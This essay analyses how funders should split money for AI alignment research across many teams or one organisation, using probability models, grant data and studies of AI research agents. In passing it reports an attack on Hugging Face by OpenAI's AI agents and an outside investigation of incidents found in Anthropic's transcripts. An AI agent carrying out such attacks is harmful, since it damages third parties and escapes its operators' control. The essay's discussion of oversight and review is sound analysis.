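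A second solution can also be useful if the first is unattractive. If developers have an independent 50% chance of accepting each of two working methods, they have a 75% chance of accepting at least one. This gives a funder some reason to keep supporting a cheaper approach after an expensive one has succeeded.

### Research that speeds up AI or reassures people wrongly

Safety research can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came partly from alignment research, and it later helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT. Companies might have found another way to do this, so the method did harm only to the extent that it made dangerous systems arrive sooner.

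Loury's constant-rate model gives a rough estimate of how much lost time would cancel the benefit of an extra team. Suppose there are five equal, independent teams and developers will need a solution in ten years. A sixth team adds a fifth to the combined rate of success, which improves the odds as long as its work shortens the ten years by less than a sixth, or 20 months. In general, the nth team breaks even if it uses up 1/n of the remaining time, which for a twentieth team is six months.

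Most small teams probably hasten the arrival of dangerous AI by days at most, since AI companies do far more capabilities research. The danger comes mainly from the rare result that is useful to every developer. A funder could therefore ask each team in advance what it would do with such a result, instead of turning down every project that might make AI more useful.

False reassurance can do harm even when the research behind it makes a system safer. Suppose a developer will deploy a system only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. At first it correctly estimates the risk at 20%, so it waits. Research then lowers the real risk to 15%, but the developer overestimates the improvement and thinks the risk is 4%. It now deploys the system, which raises the chance of a catastrophe from zero to 15%. If the developer would have deployed the system anyway, the same research would have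 cut the risk from 20% to 15%.

Partial progress is therefore safest when people describe its limits accurately. A funder can help by paying teams to report which conditions they haven't tested and by not making the next grant depend on a claim of success.

### When one team can act for everyone

A single team can do harm by releasing, for example, a method that makes AI much more dangerous, so safety depends on every team avoiding this mistake. If twenty teams each have a 2% chance of making it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

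The benefit of an extra team can also shrink faster than the harm. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of solving alignment and a 2% chance of causing a harmful release. The first team adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a solution and 2 points to the chance of a harmful release, but the twentieth adds only 1.35 points and 1.36 points respectively. If a harmful release would be as bad as a solution would be good, nineteen teams are enough, even if the twentieth costs nothing.

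Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning people can each take an action that would affect everyone, but they judge its value differently. If each acts on their own judgement, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everybody. As the group grows, it becomes more likely that somebody will make a large enough mistake to act when they shouldn't.

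For example, suppose five teams know of the same result, and publishing it would do one unit of net harm. Each team estimates the value of publishing with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit, and publishes if its estimate is positive. A single team would publish 16% of the time. With five independent teams, at least one publishes 58% of the time, although none is careless or means harm.

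Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that the members of such a group share what they know, or follow a collective decision such as a vote. If they can't talk to each other, each should consider that their choice matters only if everyone else has decided not to act, which is a reason to doubt the case for acting. In the example, a majority vote would cut the chance of publication from 58% to 3%.

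Letting any team block publication would stop even more harmful results from being published, but it would also stop many good ones. If publishing would do one unit of good, all five teams would agree to it only 42% of the time, while a majority would agree 97% of the time. Joint review by majority vote therefore seems better than a veto for most alignment research. A veto may still be right for a few results that could do far more harm than good.

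The teams have to agree on such a rule before one of them has something to publish. A funder can make agreement a condition of its grants, but a team with other sources of money can refuse. Review also spreads knowledge of the dangerous result, so it should involve a small group and begin with a general description.

### Rival teams as reviewers

Extra teams can also reduce false passes by looking for flaws in each other's work. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* noted that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but usually quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. As evidence, the commenter cited contests in which programmers hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

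Wentworth replied that if some flaws are hard to confirm even after someone points them out, people would mostly miss them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. He also thought juries often can't tell which lawyer is right. Another participant asked how finding one problem after another could ever show that none remained. Finding problems can't show that, but it can lower the share of false proposals that survive.

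Suppose that in the five-team example each of the four rivals has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a false proposal that has passed the test, and that developers accept every correct criticism. If the rivals miss flaws independently, 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the false passes survive. The chance of adopting a working solution rises from 26% to 35%, and the chance of adopting a false one falls from 53% to 17%. For the expected benefit to exceed the expected harm, a working solution then has to do only about half as much good as a false one does harm, instead of twice as much.

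If the rivals have the same blind spots, 70% of the false passes remain, and most of the proposals that developers could adopt are still false. The teams with the most unusual assumptions may therefore be the most useful critics, even if their own approaches are unlikely to succeed. They also have to be willing to criticise, which may be difficult in a small field where a rival could later review their grant applications.

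Outside review can help before the reviewers have started. Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate its four incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. While collecting records for METR, it noticed a set that this search had missed, and found the fourth incident there. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The agreement gives METR an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. A small alignment team that wants to check a company's work would need similar terms, which it won't get through money alone.

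A funder can also pay one team just to look for flaws in the others' work. Without a reviewer, six research teams have a 28% chance of giving developers a working solution and a 57% chance of giving them a false one. If the sixth team instead reviews the other five and finds the flaw in half of their false passes, both chances are 31%. If it finds the flaw in only a tenth, the chance of a working solution is 27%, slightly lower than with six research teams, but the chance of a false one is 49% rather than 57%.

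## One large organisation or many small teams

Teams can check each other's work whether or not they share an employer, so a funder still has to decide how many organisations to fund. Two funders made very different choices in 2026. In February the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which had over £27 million. In July Resolution, a new non-profit, announced $160 million in funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

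### Sixty small grants

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new partners later raised the total to £27 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty succeeded, fewer than one in thirteen of the original applications.

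Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The projects come from fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how incentives, and choices about what an AI remembers, could shape its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results easier to predict. These projects don't have much in common, so a discovery that undermined one might not affect the others.

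OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for roughly 12 average grants. OpenAI said the money would not affect how the institute chose projects, but would let it fund more of the projects reviewers had already approved. OpenAI thinks AI companies are well placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no special advantage in many other kinds of useful work.

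The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in a press release of 20 February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer. But the UK AI Security Institute now says on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

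The institute doesn't explain the change there. Some of the people who ran the project have since left to start Resolution, including Alex Holness-Tofts, who led the project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Their departure may have made a second round harder to run, though budgets or priorities could also have changed. Whatever the reason, researchers counting on a second round depended on one institution's plans, even though the fund had more than a dozen backers.

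### One grant of $160 million

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. The founders doubt that the mostly experimental work at AI companies will give anyone good reason to be confident in a superhuman system before training it. They want to provide such reasons by combining theory with experiments, and are relying heavily on AI to speed up the work.

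None of the methods that Resolution's founders know of is highly likely to succeed by itself, and they hope to build confidence by exploring many at once. This is the portfolio argument, but they use it to justify one organisation.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Over £27 million, about $36 million | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
| Recipients | 60 projects in eight countries | One organisation, with its main office in Berkeley |
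| Source of the money | Governments, companies and philanthropic funders | Coefficient Giving alone at the start |
| Time to decide | About seven months from launch to awards | Six weeks from first conversation to confirmation |
| Who directs the research | The leaders of each project | Research directors who report to Irving |

Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Even without the conditional part, it is about three times the size of the Alignment Project's whole first round. Resolution says the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Unlike the conditions on the staged grants discussed earlier, these concern the organisation's growth, not whether its research is working.

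Resolution is likely to grow quickly. At its launch it expected to have 40 to 80 full-time staff after two years, but a later job advertisement on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes it as growing to more than 60 in six months. Spread over 60 people for three years, the $108 million base grant would provide $600,000 per person per year, including computing, which is about what the Alignment Project gave to an average project. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities, and most of the promising research it hopes to automate will need a lot of paid access to AI models.

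Coefficient could have used the $108 million for about 180 grants of the Alignment Project's average size, but it might have struggled to find enough recipients. The institute's shortlist contained only 41 proposals that it didn't fund, and funding them all at the average grant size would have cost about $25 million. Anyone spending much more would have had to accept proposals that failed the first selection or find researchers who hadn't applied. But OpenAI's contribution suggests that some good projects still needed money. The Alignment Project could probably have been somewhat larger, but perhaps not five times larger, without a drop in quality.

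### The case for concentration

A common reason to concentrate money is that very few people have good ideas about alignment. In 2022 a commenter on an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why MIRI didn't hire many more second-tier researchers. A MIRI staff member replied that the organisation most needed people who could generate promising new ideas, and that such people seemed to be rare. It also lacked executives who could run large projects without much help from Yudkowsky and still keep whatever was hopeful about his ideas.

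Kidd's example of how much one such person can change is MIRI, which had frozen hiring for a long time but immediately hired five people after a researcher named Vivek joined. Kidd thinks it is fairly easy to train or hire engineers and other contributors once there is somebody to lead them. So if a funder has money for ten teams but can find only three good leaders, seven of the teams may do little.

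But while a shortage of leaders is a reason to be selective about people, it doesn't show that the existing leaders should all work in one organisation. Three leaders could run three organisations, and the MIRI staff member wanted something much closer to that. He thought a good way to find a direction that would excite MIRI's senior researchers was "for hundreds of people to try hundreds of different angles of attack". Much of the field could then move to whichever approach worked. He also said it would be crazy not to fund everyone whose ideas had a shred of hope, whether at MIRI or elsewhere.

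Resolution argues that these people achieve more together. Timaeus's mathematics might show when during training a developer can best influence a model, but not what behaviour the developer should aim for. Research on supervising very capable AI might identify that behaviour, but it depends on knowing what models are likely to learn. Similarly, a mathematician may prove that the best strategies in a debate between two AIs are safe, but the proof is useless if ordinary training never leads the AIs to those strategies. Learning theory might show whether it does.

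Suppose a working solution needs two parts, and each of two teams has an independent 30% chance of producing each part. A team working alone has a 9% chance of producing both, so there is a 17% chance that at least one team has a solution. If the teams can use each other's parts, the chance of a solution rises to 26%.

Separate teams could get this gain by publishing their results, but Resolution argues that this would be too slow. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superhuman AI arrives in three years, they get about six exchanges, while people in one building can talk every day. The founders say they learned this partly from working together when they still belonged to two organisations. That experience supports frequent contact, but it also shows that two organisations can work together closely.

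The costs of computing and security are a more solid reason to merge. AI companies may keep their best models from the public for some time, and Resolution expects them to share these models only with organisations that have good security. If adequate security costs $3 million a year, five organisations with $10 million each would spend 30% of their money on it, while one organisation with $50 million would spend 6%. Separate organisations could reduce this difference by sharing a secure facility. Resolution hopes to share its tools for automated research with others, but says it isn't clear how this would fit with the security companies may demand.

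Resolution says a large organisation can also raise money more easily. It expects to need at least ten times its original target of $100–150 million if its early work goes well. Easier fundraising is a real advantage for Resolution, but it is a weaker reason for the field to favour one large organisation. If donors would rather write one large cheque than twenty smaller ones, a fund could accept the cheque and divide the money among teams.

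### Whether internal bets are independent

Resolution has tried to keep its research varied. A handful of directors will each run a division, with considerable freedom to choose its research, staff and culture. The subjects will depend on which directors join, but could include ways to supervise very capable AI, the mathematics of learning, game theory, and methods for estimating the chance that a model does something very rare. This is a much wider range than most alignment organisations have attempted.

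But the divisions will have several things in common that separate teams might not. The directors all report to Irving, and he and the other founders will presumably have a large say in choosing them. People who do well in the interviews are likely to share some of the founders' taste in research. All the divisions also accept that theory can give people more confidence in AI and that AI can do much of the research. If AI agents turn out to be poor at finding useful theory, every division could fall behind at once. And if Coefficient stops paying before another donor arrives, they all lose their funding.

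Suppose five research bets in separate organisations each have an independent 10% chance of success, which gives a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. Merging the organisations raises each bet's chance to 13%, but adds a risk that one organisational problem ruins all five. Without that problem, the chance of at least one success is 50%, so merging is worthwhile if the problem's probability is below about 18%. If merging raises each bet's chance only to 11%, the limit is about 7%.

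Only problems that separate organisations would avoid should count towards that limit. A decision by Irving to close a promising division would count. Coefficient running out of money would not count if it were also the only funder of the five separate teams. The shared-assumption model described earlier applies to both divisions and separate organisations, because separating teams doesn't remove the assumptions they share.

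Resolution thinks AI companies have concentrated most of their safety research on too few approaches, and that people who join a company to try something else find it hard to resist more urgent work. It admits that the same "pull to uniformity" could affect its own organisation. To counter this, it plans to make a portfolio of approaches part of its culture from the start and to support outside groups.

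Culture seems a weak way to protect the divisions' different approaches under a deadline. If one division reported exciting results in 2027 and its director asked for most of the computing budget, Irving would have to tell the other directors to continue at full strength with approaches that look worse. He could make this easier by promising each division its own budget for several years, including money for computing, and letting a director leave with the remaining money after a serious disagreement. Coefficient could have asked for these terms, though they would also make it harder for Resolution to expand a division that deserves it.

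The Alignment Project's 60 recipients aren't fully independent either. They all passed the same selection process, and the institute's alignment researchers helped shape many of their proposals and offer continuing advice. Some of those researchers now work at Resolution, the organisation that received the largest grant, so the same small group has influenced both Resolution and the Alignment Project.

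### The case for separate teams

The alignment field has some experience of depending on one organisation. For years MIRI was the obvious place for anyone worried about AI to donate or apply for a job, and by 2022 some people in the field were calling it a central point of failure. MIRI kept much of its work private, so outsiders often couldn't tell what it had tried or why those attempts had failed. This made it hard for them to learn from its work, so they had to trust its judgement or risk repeating its mistakes.

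Not all the critics wanted to break MIRI up. One suggested that it remain a central place for private discussion but run several small internal teams with different approaches, which sounds a lot like Resolution. The newer organisations were also less varied than one might expect from their number, since several worked on related ideas that suited the kind of AI then in use. The critics were therefore objecting to secrecy and a lack of variety as well as size. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused, which should avoid part of the problem.

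Separate teams are better protected against a leader's mistake. If a director at Resolution thinks Irving is wrong about an important question, she can argue, but he is still her boss. The leader of another organisation can continue her own work without his agreement. Resolution chose to stay outside AI companies partly because "we might need to yell" if research shows that alignment is harder than people hope. For the same reason, the field needs somebody outside Resolution who can say that it is wrong.

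A large new organisation may also weaken existing ones. Resolution concedes that a shortage of experienced researchers already makes it hard to spend money well, and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting from the same pool. Much of Timaeus's leadership has joined Resolution. If 40 of its first 60 employees would otherwise have done alignment research elsewhere, funding it has added 20 people to the field rather than 60, plus any extra work the other 40 do because they are together.

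Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. This is understandable for a group that expects superhuman AI within a few years, but future research leaders still need training. Kidd thinks they develop best with an experienced mentor and a group of peers, who can teach them and encourage them to criticise their teachers. Some of the Alignment Project's grants go to universities, where students may get this kind of training. Resolution itself wants the field to create more positions for young researchers with their own ideas.

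Coefficient Giving is also funding separate organisations. Its article *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that part of Coefficient's job is to help create organisations that should exist but don't. Coefficient gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

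Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders of other organisations through *Project Tailwind*. The programme offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams. The larger amount is an eighth of Resolution's grant, so Coefficient could fund several such organisations for the same money if it could find the founders. These founders don't have to come from the existing alignment community. Those of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) include cryptographers who want to define safety precisely and then design systems with guarantees, much as their field did with secure communication.

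RESI and Resolution both want theoretical reasons to trust an AI before people use it. RESI's founders learned to think about guarantees in a different field and don't work for Irving, so they may notice different mistakes, even though a funder might see the two efforts as duplicates. Comparing RESI's work with that of Resolution's divisions would be more useful if the two organisations exchanged their failed attempts as well as their papers.

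### Evidence on team and grant size

Research on science in general gives some support to small teams. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. It uses the citations in later work to measure whether each one opened a new direction or developed an existing one.

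For a paper, they counted later papers that cited it but none of its references (a), cited both the paper and its references (b), or cited only its references (c). The score is

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the older references, D is 0.4, and people are mostly treating the paper as a new starting point. If instead 20 cite only the new paper and 60 cite both, D is −0.4, which suggests that the paper mostly developed earlier work.

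As teams grew from one person to 50, the typical paper dropped by about 70 percentiles on this measure of disruption, the typical patent by about 30 and the typical software project by about 50. Single-author papers were as likely as five-author papers to be among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. Differences in subject explained only a small part of the pattern. The same people tended to produce less disruptive work when they joined larger teams.

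But ten-person teams were more likely than small ones to write a highly cited paper, and Wu, Wang and Evans concluded that science needs both large and small teams. The measure also has weaknesses. A long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's references, which lowers the paper's score even if its main idea is new. And nobody assigned researchers to teams at random, so people may choose small teams when they have an unusual idea.

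The biggest difficulty in applying the study to the choice between Resolution and 60 grants is that it measured how many people worked on each paper, not how large their employer was. Three people at an organisation of 60 can still write a paper together. The result is therefore a better argument for Resolution's small divisions than against Resolution itself, as long as the divisions don't gradually merge into one large team.

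In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) compared the grants of Canadian university researchers in three scientific disciplines with four measures of their published work over four years: number of papers, total citations, citations to the most cited paper, and number of highly cited papers. Researchers with larger grants did somewhat better, but the relationship was weak, and impact usually rose less than proportionally with funding. Researchers who also had funding from Canada's health research council were no more productive than those without it, and increasing a researcher's grant didn't reliably increase their impact.

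The two measures of highly cited work are the most relevant, because a funder looking for one solution cares about the best result. If large grants had produced rare but much bigger discoveries, these measures should have shown it, and they didn't. Suppose impact rises with the square root of a grant. Quadrupling one researcher's grant would then double that person's impact, while using the same money to give four researchers the original amount each would quadruple the total.

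Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely for their literature review, *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely, and many of the empirical studies found that extra money brought constant or diminishing returns. They concluded that the evidence casts doubt on the trend towards larger grants for fewer researchers.

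That evidence mainly concerns ordinary academic grants, with results measured by papers and citations. It is little help in judging a jump from $600,000 to $160 million, or research that can't start without expensive computing and secure access to a company's model. In the earlier calculations, the best team size depends on costs like these. But the studies are probably a fair guide to funding a mathematician who needs two students and some computing credits, and many of the Alignment Project's grants are of this kind.

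### How AI research agents change the choice

A small team can now use AI agents to do work that once needed more staff. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. After five more days, the agents recovered 97%. Their roughly 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, which the Alignment Project's smallest grants could have covered.

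Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the agents' best method in training one of its production models. A small team could have paid for the agents' search but probably not for that test, so agents may reduce the cost of having ideas more than the cost of showing that they work. Large organisations and AI companies therefore have an important role even if most of the ideas come from elsewhere.

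In an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, Claude found fixes for ten known alignment failures. This suggests that a researcher with a well-defined failure and a quick way to measure progress may need far fewer colleagues than before. Agents are less helpful to a researcher still deciding which failure matters or how to measure progress well.

Resolution believes that this kind of judgement is now the scarce resource. Agents can run experiments and have begun to do serious mathematics, but they are worse than the best people at choosing a useful definition or deciding which result is worth pursuing. Resolution wants to bring together people with good judgement, record how they work and use the records to improve its agents. One excellent researcher might then direct far more work. But the same agents could let her leave and run her own organisation with three colleagues, so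 it isn't obvious that automation favours Resolution's structure.

### When many agents are copies of one model

A funder who pays 60 teams may get less variety than expected if the teams all rely on the same AI model for their research. Even with different leaders, the teams can receive similar suggestions, overlook the same objection and accept the same faulty argument. In their coding experiment, Ron and colleagues found this kind of overlap among AI-written programs, even though the programs came from many different models.

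In its April experiment, Anthropic gave each copy of Claude a different starting point, and even a vague suggestion about which kind of method to consider was enough to help. When the copies all started in the same place, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still did much better than the human researchers. A funder with several teams gets different starting points without having to invent them, as long as the teams tell their agents what they believe and don't just ask the agents what to do.

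In the August study, Chen and colleagues found no association between broader exploration and better results. This may not contradict the April finding, because the studies used different methods. In April, Anthropic chose the starting points and compared the results. In August, the researchers measured how widely the agents had searched. An agent may search widely because its first ideas failed, which could hide a benefit from variety.

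A model misses the same mistakes whatever its starting point. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its projects. If another copy of the same model reviews the work and misses 80% of them, 8% of the projects still contain a serious mistake. If a different company's model misses only 30%, the figure is 3%. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other, and to use both proofs and experiments to reject bad results. Small teams can do the same if their grants include access to more than one model.

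Proofs are especially useful because a computer can check each step, whichever model wrote it. But a valid proof may rest on assumptions that don't describe a real AI. Resolution acknowledges that its proofs will cover simplified cases and will still need experiments. If the same model chooses the assumptions, writes the proof and designs the experiment, all three could miss the same feature of the real system. Someone who expects a different kind of failure may then help more than another thousand hours of agent work.

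Resolution cites uncertainty about whether automation will succeed in time as another reason to keep several research approaches in one organisation, where a division that finds a problem can warn the others. Separate organisations would hear about the problem more slowly, but they are also less likely to have built all their work on the same system before anyone finds the problem.

### How much depends on one funder

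Organisations with separate leaders can still depend on the same source of money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of funders, estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, Longview Philanthropy about $60 million, SFF $35 million, Macroscopic $30 million and Schmidt Sciences $10 million. By these estimates, Coefficient provided about three-quarters of the money from these five funders.

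The figures suggest that Coefficient was the main source of large donations for independent groups in 2025. They don't show that it pays for three-quarters of all alignment research, because they cover AI safety in general rather than alignment alone, count some money twice when one funder gives to another, and leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams.

Most of Coefficient's money has come from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). But Coefficient supports many recipients, making 226 AI safety grants in 2025 that averaged about $1.8 million each. Redwood Research, one of the organisations OpenAI asked to analyse the July attack on Hugging Face by its AI agents, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Berger, Coefficient's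 CEO, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure would not exist without philanthropy. He also said that the government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, which makes them an unreliable replacement.

Depending on one funder affects which approaches get funded. Suppose an unusual proposal has a 30% chance of persuading any one funder. If four funders decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 76%. That falls back to 30% if the other three follow the largest funder's opinion or refuse to support a group it has rejected.

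The bulletin forecasts that Coefficient's share will fall in 2026, even though its AI safety giving may rise to $1 billion. Longview may give $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, may give $250 million. With smaller amounts from four others, the seven funders would give about $1.77 billion, of which Coefficient would provide 56%. A funder can easily fall short of these amounts if it can't find enough good recipients.

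Much more money may follow if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the sales could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion to all causes. If just 1% of that $37 billion went to alignment, the field would receive $370 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient gave to all AI safety in 2025.

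More donors won't necessarily mean more independent decisions. Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money, so thousands of Anthropic shareholders could rely on the same few grantmakers. Many of the donors would also own shares in companies whose safety methods the research might discredit. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding work elsewhere, which adds another group that can approve grants, but Coefficient supplied that money and Resolution's staff will choose who gets it. An alignment team turned down by both Coefficient and Resolution would still need a donor who doesn't take advice from either.
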